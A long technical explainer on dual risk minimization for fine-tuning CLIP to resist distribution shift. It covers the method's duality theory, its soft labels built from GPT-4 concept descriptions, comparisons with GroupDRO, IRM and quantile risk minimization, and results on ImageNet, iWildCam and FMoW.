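If $r$ is very high, the cap has no effect and the problem is ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM). As $r$ falls toward the lowest worst-case risk that any model can reach, the problem turns into worst-case risk minimization (WRM). Below that level, no model satisfies the cap.

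Li and colleagues argue that a robust model should perform well on average across all the domains it may encounter, and acceptably in the worst of them. The formula only partly matches this argument, because $R_s$ is the risk in the training domain, not an average over domains. The two are close if the training data are representative, but they may differ considerably on Dollar Street-DA, whose test photographs come from continents absent from the training data.

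"All possible domains" also includes domains where no model can identify the animals, such as a camera trap that produces only black pictures. The safest prediction there gives all classes the same probability. If $\mathcal D$ contains one such camera for each of iWildCam's 182 classes, the worst-case risk cannot fall below $\ln 182\approx 5.2$. A cap that high would also allow a model to give the correct class a probability of about half a percent in every daylight picture. The cap is useful only if $\mathcal D$ excludes domains where identification is impossible, but the paper's definition includes them.

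### The dual problem

A common way to handle a constraint is to put a price on violating it. With a price, or multiplier, $\mu\ge 0$, the dual problem is

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \min_\theta\Big[R_s(\theta)+\mu\big(\max_{d\in\mathcal D}R_d(\theta)-r\big)\Big].$$

The inner minimum finds the best model for a given multiplier $\mu$, and the outer maximum finds the $\mu$ at which that minimum is highest. The result never exceeds the best training risk under the cap, since the added term is zero or negative for any model that satisfies the cap. If *strong duality* holds, the two values are equal, and one can fix the multiplier at its best value $\mu^*$, drop the constant $-\mu^*r$, and minimise $R_s(\theta)+\mu^*\max_d R_d(\theta)$ without a constraint.

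An invented example with two domains shows how this works and when it fails.

| Predictor | Risk in training domain | Risk in the other domain | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Without the constant, the total is $0.5+0.5\mu$ for A and $0.15+1.5\mu$ for B. The totals are equal at $\mu=0.35$. B has the lower total below that value, and A has the lower total above it.

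Now suppose the cap is 1.0. Of A and B, only A satisfies it, with a training risk of 0.5. In the dual problem, the totals including the constant are $0.5-0.5\mu$ for A and $0.15+0.5\mu$ for B. The dual value is the highest value that the smaller total reaches, which is 0.325 at $\mu=0.35$, where the two totals are equal. This is 0.175 below A's training risk, so strong duality does not hold.

The duality gap arose because the user could choose only A or B, and choosing between them at random closes it. If the user tosses a fair coin for each picture, the expected risk is $(0.5+0.15)/2=0.325$ in the training domain and $(0.5+1.5)/2=1.0$ in the other. The second risk meets the cap exactly, and the training risk equals the dual value.

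Averaging the predicted probabilities works even better than tossing a coin. Suppose A gives the correct class a probability of 0.61 in both domains, while B gives it 0.86 in the training domain and 0.22 in the other, matching the risks in the table. The averages, 0.73 and 0.41, give losses of about 0.31 and 0.88, compared with 0.325 and 1.0 for the coin toss. Because $-\log$ is convex, the loss of an average probability is never higher than the average of the losses.

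Li and colleagues use this property to prove strong duality. The risk in each domain is convex in the predicted probabilities, so the maximum risk across domains is convex too. Strong duality then follows from Slater's condition, as long as at least one predictor keeps this maximum strictly below the cap.

### From the theorem to a tuned weight

The proof relies on the risk being convex in the predictor, but training changes a network's weights, and the risk is not convex in those. The proof also assumes that the average of any two available predictors is available. A network of fixed size may be unable to reproduce the averaged probabilities of two others, and averaging their weights generally gives different predictions. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2024) establishes strong duality without a convex loss, but its argument works in infinite dimensions,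 whereas a network has finitely many weights. A very large network might approximate the averages closely enough to make the duality gap small, but the theorem does not show this.

This weakness is limited because part of the argument does not require convexity. Suppose a model minimizes $R_s+\mu\max_d R_d$ for some positive $\mu$. Any other model with the same or a lower worst-case risk must have at least as high a training risk, or its total would be lower. The model therefore has the lowest training risk possible when worst-case risk is capped at the model's own level. So minimizing the total for any positive $\mu$ solves the constrained problem for some cap.

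Minimizing the total can miss a good compromise. For example, a third predictor C, with a training risk of 0.35 and a worst-case risk of 1.0, is the best of the three when worst-case risk is capped at 1.0. But B has a lower total than C whenever $\mu$ is below 0.4, and A has a lower total than C whenever $\mu$ is above 0.3, so no multiplier selects C.

The choice of multiplier departs further from the theory. Solving for $\mu$ would require comparing the worst-case risk with the cap during training and raising $\mu$ while the risk exceeded the cap. Nobody can measure the worst-case risk over all possible domains, and Li and colleagues never set a cap. They try weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the second loss and keep the one that does best on ID validation data. These data come from the training domain, so they can't be used to check whether a model would satisfy a cap in other domains.

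The candidate weights also exclude 0, which would reduce DRM to FLYP. On ImageNet, FLYP's ID accuracy is slightly higher than DRM's at any of the five weights, so if 0 had been included, selection by ID accuracy alone would have removed the second loss. The decision to use a second loss was therefore made before tuning, based on the robustness argument. This is a reasonable way to design a method, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the chosen weight.

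### A stand-in for the worst-case risk

The maximum risk over all domains still cannot be computed. If the domains are diverse enough, any non-core feature will mislead the model in at least one of them. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with the lowest possible worst-case risk must rely on core features alone. They therefore replace the maximum with a measure of how far the model departs from an ideal predictor that uses only those features.

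Suppose that an oracle could extract the core features from a picture, and report its uncertainty where they are unclear. Let $p_c(y\mid x)$ be the best prediction from the oracle's output. The stand-in for the worst-case risk is

$$R_s^c(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_s}\Big[-\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y}p_c(y\mid x)\log\hat p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],$$

and the DRM objective is

$$\min_\theta\ R_s(\theta)+\lambda R_s^c(\theta),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

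Both terms use the same training images. The first compares the model's predictions with the labels, and the second compares them with soft labels from the ideal predictor. The ideal predictor does not exist, so the method uses CLIP and concept descriptions to estimate $p_c$.

If both terms apply to the same prediction, the objective has a simple solution. For a flexible enough model, the best prediction is

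$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_s(y\mid x)+\lambda\,p_c(y\mid x)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $p_s(y\mid x)$ is the frequency of class $y$ among training pictures that look like $x$. Take the distant figure knee-deep in powder. Suppose that 95 percent of such pictures in the training domain show skis, and that the barely visible core features alone would justify a probability of 50 percent. With $\lambda=3$, the best prediction is about 61 percent. The snow still counts as evidence, but for much less than ERM would give it. (The finished method applies the two terms to separate predictions from one network, so this formula describes the general objective only.)

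The same formula implies that the stand-in is limited, because the second term, in its ideal form, only discourages the use of backgrounds in pictures where the object is hard to make out. In a picture of skis on a shop wall, for example, the core features are clear, so the ideal predictor gives *skis* a probability near 1, close to the label's probability of 1. If the core features were clear in every training picture, $R_s^c$ would equal $R_s$, and the objective would be $(1+\lambda)R_s$, which has the same minimum as ERM.

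The true worst-case risk, by contrast, penalises a model that relies on snow even when the skis are in plain view. Li and colleagues present clear skis on a misleading background as the case where ERM does badly. The estimated soft labels are less certain than the ideal ones, so in practice the second term can affect clear pictures too. That effect depends on how the labels are estimated, and the derivation does not account for it.

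### Varied images and a faithful predictor

The replacement assumes that the training images are "fairly diverse", in the paper's words. This diversity is needed to distinguish a model that relies on snow from one that relies on the shape of the skis. Suppose the ideal predictor gives *skis* a probability of 0.95 in every picture of skis. The shape model agrees with it everywhere, while the snow model agrees at ski resorts but gives 0.10 in shops. If 5 percent of the training pictures come from shops, the snow model's $R_s^c$ is higher by 0.10. If none do, the two models have the same $R_s^c$, even though the snow model's loss on shop pictures is still higher by 2.25.

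$R_s^c$ is lowest when the model matches the ideal predictor on the training images. Whether the match extends to kinds of images absent from training depends on generalisation. $R_s^c$ is therefore not an estimate of the worst-case risk, and a bound on one does not bound the other.

The estimate of the ideal predictor also has to depend only on the core features. If it gives *skis* extra probability because of the snow, the second loss trains the fine-tuned model to do the same, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the problem worse.

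Even a perfect oracle would leave some ambiguity. A spotted cat in a blurry photo might be a jaguar or an ocelot, and the best guess depends on how common each is at that site. Li and colleagues' data model lets these frequencies change between domains, so when the core features are unclear, there may be no single $p_c$ that is best in every domain.

### GroupDRO

Older methods do not need an ideal predictor because they use training data from several domains or groups. Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimises the largest loss among the training groups and needs no group labels at test time. In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land.

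The risk on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of their individual risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model with a low maximum risk over the groups therefore keeps a low risk however their proportions change. This guarantee does not extend to a background that appears in none of the groups, such as a desert.

Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network can make the method ineffective. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the photographs show blond men. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

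| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard training, the networks classified almost every training picture correctly, including those of the rare groups. All the group losses were close to zero, so minimising the largest one changed little. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents this near-perfect fit, so the network loses accuracy in some groups, and which groups those are depends on which of the two objectives is used. This explains the CelebA results well but the Waterbirds results less completely, because GroupDRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds with standard training.

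The gap between training and test accuracy can also differ between groups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant to tune, so that training gives small groups more weight.

DRM's second loss can continue to influence a network that fits all its training labels. A network that gives every label a probability of 1 has no ordinary loss left, but its second loss is still high wherever the soft label is less certain.

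### Invariant risk minimization

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) also try to minimize the largest risk over all possible domains, which they call environments, including extreme ones such as a world where the Sun has been switched off. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment.

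Their example has three quantities. $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$. One training environment has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other has $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear predictions use these coefficients:

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
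| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

$X_2$ is the better predictor in both environments, so ERM gives it most of the weight. But $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and in a new environment something else may determine it. If $X_2$ is a million there, the prediction is absurd. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both environments, and IRM uses this as the sign that the relation will hold elsewhere.

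Minimizing the worse of the two training environments' risks does not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks, and every such average favours $X_2$. This is a serious objection to GroupDRO when all the groups share the same spurious cue. It does not apply to the problem DRM starts from, because the maximum there also covers domains where $X_2$ is useless.

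Formally, IRM looks for a feature extractor such that one final classifier is optimal in all training environments at once. This is hard to compute, since checking each candidate means solving another optimisation problem per environment. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If making the output slightly larger or smaller would lower the risk in environment $e$, the predictor is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive. The predictor $X_1$ has no penalty in either environment. A compromise such as $0.96X_2$ is slightly too large for the first and slightly too small for the second.

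Later work found that the guarantees are narrow. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that IRMv1 is sure to find the invariant classifier only if there are more training environments than spurious correlations, and that it can still fail if each environment has too few examples. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor with a very small penalty that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all training data and the ERM solution on the rest. On test environments far enough from the training ones, this predictor behaves like ERM almost everywhere. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using spurious cues.

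Li and colleagues consider IRM's condition too demanding in practice. DRM does not require one classifier to be optimal everywhere, and it allows some use of non-core features to lower the training risk.

### Quantile risk minimization

Another response to the difficulty of the worst case is to stop guarding against every domain. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, regard domains as random draws from a distribution and aim for a risk that most of them will not exceed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the same method, with the argument that generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible. For a chosen probability $\eta$, the problem is

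$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{d}\big[R_d(\theta)\le t\big]\ge\eta .$$

With $\eta=0.9$, for instance, the method looks for the model whose risk stays below the lowest possible limit in nine domains out of ten.

The choice of $\eta$ can change which predictor is better. Suppose there are 20 equally likely domains. Predictor A has a risk of 0.5 in all of them, while B has a risk of 0.15 in 18 and 1.5 in the other two. At $\eta=0.9$, B is better, with a limit of 0.15. At $\eta=0.95$, only one domain can be excluded, so B's limit jumps to 1.5 and A is better. Hopeless domains such as the broken camera no longer dominate the result if they are rare enough, but B may be a poor choice for people in one of the two bad domains.

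Estimating a quantile close to 1 also requires many training domains, because the estimate depends on the few worst ones. Data from two countries would provide almost no information about the risk in the worst 5 percent of countries. The 243 training cameras of iWildCam allow a better estimate, provided that the new cameras resemble draws from the same distribution.

| Method | What it needs besides class labels | What it minimises or controls |
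|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | A group label for each training example | Largest risk among the training groups |
| IRM | Separate data from several environments | Total training risk, with one classifier optimal in every environment |
| Quantile risk minimization | Data from many domains, drawn like the future ones | Risk that a chosen share of domains will not exceed |
| DRM | An estimate of the core-feature predictor | Training risk plus disagreement with that predictor |

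DRM can train on a dataset without domain labels, such as ImageNet, whereas GroupDRO, IRM and quantile risk minimization would first need someone to divide the images into domains. iWildCam labels each image by camera, so all four methods can be used there. Li and colleagues compare DRM on iWildCam with other ways to fine-tune CLIP, but not with the other three methods applied to the same model. In an earlier test by Koh and colleagues, GroupDRO had a lower macro F1 than ordinary training on images from new cameras, but they used a different network, so their result doesn't show how GroupDRO would compare with DRM on CLIP.

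## Concept descriptions, soft labels and prediction in dual risk minimization

Dual risk minimization (DRM) needs an estimate of what a predictor using only core features would output for each training image. Li and colleagues obtain this estimate in six steps, using a language model and the original CLIP.

1. Ask GPT-4 for a concept description of each class, which is a short text about its appearance that leaves out its surroundings.
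2. With the original CLIP, compute the affinity of the training images with the descriptions.
3. Rescale the resulting scores separately for each class, so that they become comparable between classes.
4. Turn the rescaled scores into a soft label for each image, a training target that spreads probability over several classes.
5. Fine-tune both encoders with two losses. One compares the prediction from the default prompts with the correct class, and the other compares the prediction from the concept descriptions with the soft label.
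6. At test time, compute both predictions and average them.

The first four steps happen once, before fine-tuning, and the soft labels then stay fixed.

### Writing the descriptions

For the animals in iWildCam, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one concise sentence about each animal's visual features. They told it to leave out the animal's function, surroundings and usual environment, and gave a description of a goldfish as an example. For *cougar*, GPT-4 returned "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head," which does not include the class name. Earlier researchers had used prompts such as "Describe an image from the internet of a(n) ...", which can lead the model to describe the setting too.

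One sentence per class was not enough for the land-use classes of FMoW, so Li and colleagues asked for six sentences per class about features visible from above in any country, and averaged the six text embeddings. Surroundings are harder to leave out of these descriptions. One sentence for *road bridge* mentions the obstacles that the bridge spans, and another mentions the roads it joins. These may well be core features, since spanning an obstacle and joining roads are part of what makes something a road bridge.

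GPT-4's descriptions vary slightly from one run to the next. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues generated three descriptions of every iWildCam class and compared their affinities with 20,000 images. The standard deviation between versions averaged 0.0061, which they consider very small next to the mean affinity of 0.2659. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, however, a difference of 0.0061 changes $e^{A/\tau}$ by a factor of 1.8. The rescaling in step 3 removes any part of this difference that is the same for all images.

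A description without a class name may not give CLIP enough information to classify an image. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Accuracy was 55.3 percent with class names alone, 59.5 percent with names and descriptions, and 15.5 percent with descriptions alone. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) reports similarly poor results for language-model descriptions without class names. A description can also be wrong for a particular picture. For example, "red" and "ripe" count against every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch.

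DRM partly avoids this problem because the training label already gives the class, so the descriptions aren't needed to pick it out of 1,000. The description of that class mainly determines how certain the soft label should be, and for this it only has to rank images of the same class. For example, a cougar in plain view should score higher than one behind a bush.

### Removing the object or the background

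Li and colleagues used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, to test whether the scores follow the object. The classes include skis, balance beams and the space bar of a keyboard. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Hard ImageNet*, chose them because crowd workers for Salient ImageNet had judged as spurious all five of the features that most influenced a trained network for each class. Moayeri and colleagues had workers outline the objects. On check images with known outlines, the workers' drawings had an average overlap of 0.76 with the correct region. The objects are smaller and further from the centre than those in a comparison set of more typical ImageNet classes.

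Li and colleagues used the outlines to remove either the background or the object from all 19,097 training images. The table gives the average affinity with the text for the correct class.

| Text | Whole image | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.3473 | 0.2393 (−31.1%) | 0.3407 (−1.9%) |
| Concept description | 0.2660 | 0.2387 (−10.3%) | 0.1180 (−55.6%) |

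By this measure, a picture without the object matched the default prompt almost as well as the whole picture did. In one photograph of a balance beam, removing the beam even raised the affinity with the default prompt, from 0.367 to 0.395. The removal lowered the affinity with the concept description, "A long, thin piece of wood or metal elevated off the ground," from 0.286 to 0.123. The average affinity of 0.118 between concept descriptions and pictures without the object is close to 0.1, a typical value for an unrelated image and text.

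CLIP's affinities for the concept descriptions still depend on the background. Removing the background lowered the average affinity by 0.027. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01, a drop of that size in the affinity $A$ divides $e^{A/\tau}$ by about 15, so soft labels computed at that temperature could still depend heavily on the background.

### What masking can and cannot show

Li and colleagues do not say in their text what they put in place of the removed areas. The choice can matter, because colouring an object grey leaves its silhouette. Moayeri and colleagues therefore tried not only colouring the object grey, but also covering its whole bounding box with grey and filling the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet still predicted the original class for more than half of the images under all three treatments. The backgrounds in this dataset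 are therefore strong cues however the object is removed, at least for that model.

Large blank areas create another problem because CLIP's training images rarely contained them. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*, used CLIP to classify regions cut out along perfect outlines. The resulting segmentation had an average overlap of 20.1 percent with the correct one, compared with 66.5 percent for imperfect outlines and a perfect classifier. They attribute CLIP's poor result to the unnatural look of masked pictures, which can't be the whole explanation because CLIP did even worse when they left the background in the cropped regions.

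Other segmentation work reports mixed effects from masking. *Open-Vocabulary Segmentation with Semantic-Assisted Calibration* (2023) reports that the shape of the blank area interferes with CLIP's predictions. *Learning to Generate Text-grounded Mask for Open-world Semantic Segmentation* (2022) found that masking tended to raise the affinity with the correct text in the examples it examined, especially when it removed complicated surroundings. Some of the 31.1 percent drop for default prompts may therefore come from the odd look of the edited pictures, but it is hard to say how much.

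The comparison between the two kinds of text is more reliable than either figure alone, because Li and colleagues scored both against the same edited pictures. The pictures' odd look could explain the contrast only if it affected default prompts much more than descriptions. This is possible, since "an image of a ski" resembles the caption of an ordinary photograph and a description of a long, narrow board may suit a cut-out better, but it would not explain why removing the object produced the opposite pattern. Removing the object usually changes only a small part of the picture, yet the affinity with the description fell by more than half.

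A useful control would be to remove a piece of background of the same size and shape as the object. If affinity with the description hardly changed, the blank patch itself could not have caused the drop.

Like the heat maps in *Concept Regions Matter*, the study measures affinity with only one class, so it does not show whether the predicted class would change. Removing the background also takes away a helpful cue without adding a misleading one. Pictures of skis on a lawn or in a kitchen would be a closer test of distribution shift. The results may also be less clear for ordinary classes, because Moayeri and colleagues selected these 15 for their strong cues. The test did not include camera-trap or satellite pictures.

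### Rescaling the scores

Even a good description has some affinity with images that show none of the features it describes. This affinity varies between classes, so the softmax over raw affinities gives a poor and very uncertain estimate of the core-feature prediction. Using that estimate as the training target roughly halved DRM's scores on iWildCam.

Li and colleagues therefore compare each score with those of the training images in the class. Let $t_y^{\text{cd}}$ be the concept description of class $y$ and $\theta_0$ the original CLIP weights. Let $m_y$ and $M_y$ be the lowest and highest scores with this description among the training images labelled $y$. The score $\xi$ and its rescaled version $\gamma$ are

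$$\xi(x,y)=e^{A_{\theta_0}(x,\,t_y^{\text{cd}})/\tau},\qquad
\gamma(x,y)=\frac{\xi(x,y)-m_y}{M_y-m_y} .$$

Suppose the cougar pictures' scores with the cougar description range from 2 to 10. A picture with a score of 8 then gets $(8-2)/(10-2)=0.75$. The best-matching cougar picture gets 1 and the worst-matching gets 0.

Rescaling corrects for wording that raises a description's affinity with every image by the same amount $b$. Such wording multiplies every score for that class by $e^{b/\tau}$, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $\gamma$. Rescaling cannot remove an error that differs from image to image, such as extra affinity for pictures with snow.

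The temperature has a large effect because the rescaling comes after the exponential. The next table uses invented affinities for a class whose pictures have values from 0.20 to 0.32.

| Affinity | γ at τ = 1 | γ at τ = 0.1 | γ at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (lowest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 0.32 (highest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a temperature of 1, the rescaled score rises almost in proportion to the affinity. At 0.01, one exceptionally clear picture pushes the scores of nearly all the others close to zero. Li and colleagues do not state which temperature they used for the soft labels, but their results suggest that the labels were not this extreme. A model trained on them alone reached a macro F1 of 51.7 on familiar cameras, which would be hard to explain if most targets gave the correct class almost no probability. Anyone who reimplements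 the method should check the distribution of these values before training.

### From scores to soft labels

The rescaled score becomes the target probability of the correct class $y_x$, and the other classes share the rest in proportion to their own rescaled scores:

$$\tilde p_c(y\mid x)=
\begin{cases}
\gamma(x,y_x), & y=y_x,\\[4pt]
\big(1-\gamma(x,y_x)\big)\,\dfrac{\gamma(x,y)}{\sum_{k\ne y_x}\gamma(x,k)}, & y\ne y_x .
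\end{cases}$$

The cougar picture above scores 0.75 for *cougar*, which leaves 0.25 for the other classes. If the only other classes are *ocelot* and *jaguar*, with rescaled scores of 0.3 and 0.1, *ocelot* gets three quarters of the remainder and *jaguar* one quarter. The soft label is then 0.75 for *cougar*, 0.1875 for *ocelot* and 0.0625 for *jaguar*.

A value of 0.75 puts a picture three quarters of the way from the worst match to the best among the cougar pictures. It is not a probability in the usual sense, and a single unusual picture at either end can change the values for the whole class.

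Li and colleagues cite as an advantage of this scale that every class has at least one image with a target of 1. They do not discuss that every class also has at least one image with a target of 0 for the correct class. On that image, the second loss trains the model to predict anything but the correct class. This is sometimes appropriate. For example, an iWildCam frame labeled *ocelot* should not teach the model what an ocelot looks like if the animal had already left. But the lowest-scoring image in a class gets a target of 0 even if all the images in that class are clear.

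This rule works worst for rare classes, which strongly affect macro F1. If a species has only two training pictures and their scores differ, one gets a target of 1 and the other a target of 0, however similar the pictures are. If it has only one picture, the maximum and minimum scores are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The values for incorrect classes can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The minimum and maximum for *jaguar* come only from jaguar pictures, and a cougar picture may match the jaguar description worse than any of them. If *ocelot* still has 0.3 but *jaguar* has −0.1, the formula gives *ocelot* 0.375 and *jaguar* −0.125. With a negative target, the model can lower the loss without limit by pushing the probability of *jaguar* toward zero. Values above 1 do less harm, since the formula divides by the sum. The published formulas don't correct for negative values.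 The simplest correction would be to set them to zero, which would work only if at least one incorrect class kept a positive value.

The large *empty* class of iWildCam fits the scheme badly for a different reason. An empty picture shows only surroundings, which the instructions to GPT-4 exclude, so a description can do little more than note the absence of animals.

### Training with two sets of texts

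For $N$ labelled images, the training loss is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log\hat p_\theta^{\,\text{df}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\lambda\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y}\tilde p_c(y\mid x_i)\log\hat p_\theta^{\,\text{cd}}(y\mid x_i)\Big],$$

where $\hat p^{\,\text{df}}_\theta$ is the prediction from the default prompts and $\hat p^{\,\text{cd}}_\theta$ the prediction from the concept descriptions. In the experiments with CLIP, Li and colleagues replaced the first term with FLYP's contrastive loss.

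The second term pulls the model away from overconfidence. Suppose that for the cougar picture the descriptions currently give *cougar* 0.90, *ocelot* 0.07 and *jaguar* 0.03. The second term, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is 0.80. It would be 0.70 if the prediction matched the soft label exactly, and that is the lowest value it can take. Its derivative with respect to the affinity of the image with the description of class $k$ is

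$$\frac{\lambda}{\tau}\Big(\hat p^{\,\text{cd}}_\theta(k\mid x)-\tilde p_c(k\mid x)\Big).$$

For *cougar* the difference in brackets is $0.90-0.75=0.15$, so training lowers that affinity. Training on the correct class alone would keep raising it.

Li and colleagues regard this as a kind of self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of an earlier version of itself. Output penalties such as the one in Lipsum-FT also keep a model close to its original responses. DRM does so only for responses to the concept descriptions, and only after rescaling them using the labels.

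Li and colleagues argue against using the descriptions for both losses because the ordinary labels would weaken the link between the descriptions and the core features. If the ordinary loss trained the cougar description on every cougar picture, the description's text embedding could move toward forests and rocks, just as the embedding of "skis" moves toward snow. When each loss has its own texts, the default prompts can absorb these associations instead.

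The separation also limits the second loss, which affects the default-prompt prediction only through the shared encoders. If an image embedding has one part for the skis and another for the snow, the model can lower the second loss by matching the description to the skis alone, while the default prompt still matches both parts. The second loss encourages the image encoder to keep the core features but doesn't require it to discard the snow. Any further reduction in the background's influence has to come from how the model combines its predictions.

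### Mixing the two predictions

The soft labels depend on the correct class, so they are available only in training. At test time, the fine-tuned model makes one prediction with each set of texts and averages the probabilities:

$$\hat p^{\,\text{dual}}_\theta(y\mid x)=\beta\,\hat p^{\,\text{df}}_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-\beta)\,\hat p^{\,\text{cd}}_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=3$, the default-prompt prediction has a weight of 0.25. If the default prompts give a class 0.9 and the descriptions give it 0.5, the mixture is $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.5=0.6$. Li and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 5, over which the weight of the default prompts falls from one half to one sixth.

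With this choice of $\beta$, the mixture would be exactly the prediction that minimises the general DRM objective if the default prompts gave the best prediction from all the cues in the training domain and the descriptions gave the best prediction from the core features alone.

Here are three pictures with invented probabilities for *skis*, in a task where the only alternative is *no skis*.

| Picture | Default prompts | Concept descriptions | Mixture, λ = 3 |
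|---|---|---|---|
| Distant skier, knee-deep in powder | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Skis on a shop wall | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Snowy field without skis | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The mixture is right on all three. The default prompts alone would get the last two wrong, and the descriptions alone would leave the first undecided. With two classes and $\lambda=3$, the default prompts, however confident, can change the outcome only when the descriptions give *skis* a probability between one third and two thirds.

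How often this happens depends on how confident the two predictions are. Training with soft labels makes the predictions from the descriptions less certain, while training with ordinary labels pushes those from the default prompts toward 0 or 1. If the default prompts give *skis* a probability of 0.98 and the descriptions give it 0.40, the mixture is 0.545, so the model predicts *skis* even though the default prompts have only a quarter of the weight. On a picture with a misleading background, that prediction would be wrong.

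### Computing cost and unreliable descriptions

Li and colleagues measured the expense and running time of DRM by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the 1,000 concept descriptions, ten classes at a time, for less than 10 dollars. Computing the soft labels for 1.28 million images took under three minutes. Training took 71 seconds per 100 batches, compared with 58 for FLYP, so each pass over the data took about 58 minutes instead of 48. Over the ten passes they ran, this added less than two hours. The extra time comes mainly from running the text encoder on the concept descriptions as well as on FLYP's usual texts.

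Prediction reportedly takes 1.8 seconds per 100 batches, up from 1.5. With 1,024 images in a batch, 1.8 seconds works out to about 57,000 images per second. Computing the soft labels for 1.28 million images took under three minutes, which suggests a speed nearer 7,000 per second, so the prediction times probably leave out the image encoder. Both predictions use the same image embedding, and the text embeddings can be computed in advance, so the true increase in prediction time is likely to be well below the reported 20 percent.

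Poor descriptions are a more serious limitation than the computation required. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 described eye diseases and microscope images of breast tissue inaccurately, but they give no figures for how often this happened or how much it would harm a fine-tuned model. They also had too many descriptions to check each one. If a description is wrong, the score no longer measures how clearly an image displays its class, so a textbook example of a disease could get a lower target than a blurry one. CLIP may also have learned too little about such images to score them accurately, even with a correct description. Li and colleagues suggest having experts correct the descriptions, or having a multimodal model write them from typical images of each class.

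## What dual risk minimization gains and which parts produce the gain

Dual risk minimization (DRM) scored higher than FLYP on the shifted data of all five benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. FLYP is the most informative baseline because DRM becomes FLYP when λ, the weight of the second loss, is zero. The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/16, with 95 percent confidence intervals over five training runs.

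| Benchmark and score | FLYP | DRM | FLYP with WiSE-FT | DRM with WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ID accuracy | 82.6 ± 0.0 | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 82.9 ± 0.0 | 82.4 ± 0.2 |
| ImageNet, OOD accuracy (average of five variants) | 60.2 ± 0.1 | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 63.2 ± 0.1 | 64.0 ± 0.2 |
| iWildCam, ID macro F1 | 52.2 ± 0.6 | 54.1 ± 0.5 | 52.5 ± 0.6 | 55.3 ± 0.4 |
| iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | 35.6 ± 1.2 | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 37.1 ± 1.2 | 41.4 ± 0.7 |
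| FMoW, ID accuracy | 68.6 ± 0.2 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.2 |
| FMoW, OOD accuracy (worst region) | 41.3 ± 0.8 | 45.9 ± 1.1 | 42.0 ± 0.9 | 46.1 ± 0.8 |

Without weight averaging, DRM leads under shift by 3.0 points on ImageNet, 4.4 on iWildCam and 4.6 on FMoW, which is well outside the intervals. With WiSE-FT, the lead stays above 4 points on iWildCam and FMoW but shrinks to 0.8 on ImageNet. (The paper's text gives this last lead as a relative gain of 1.9 percent, but the scores in its table give 1.3 percent.)

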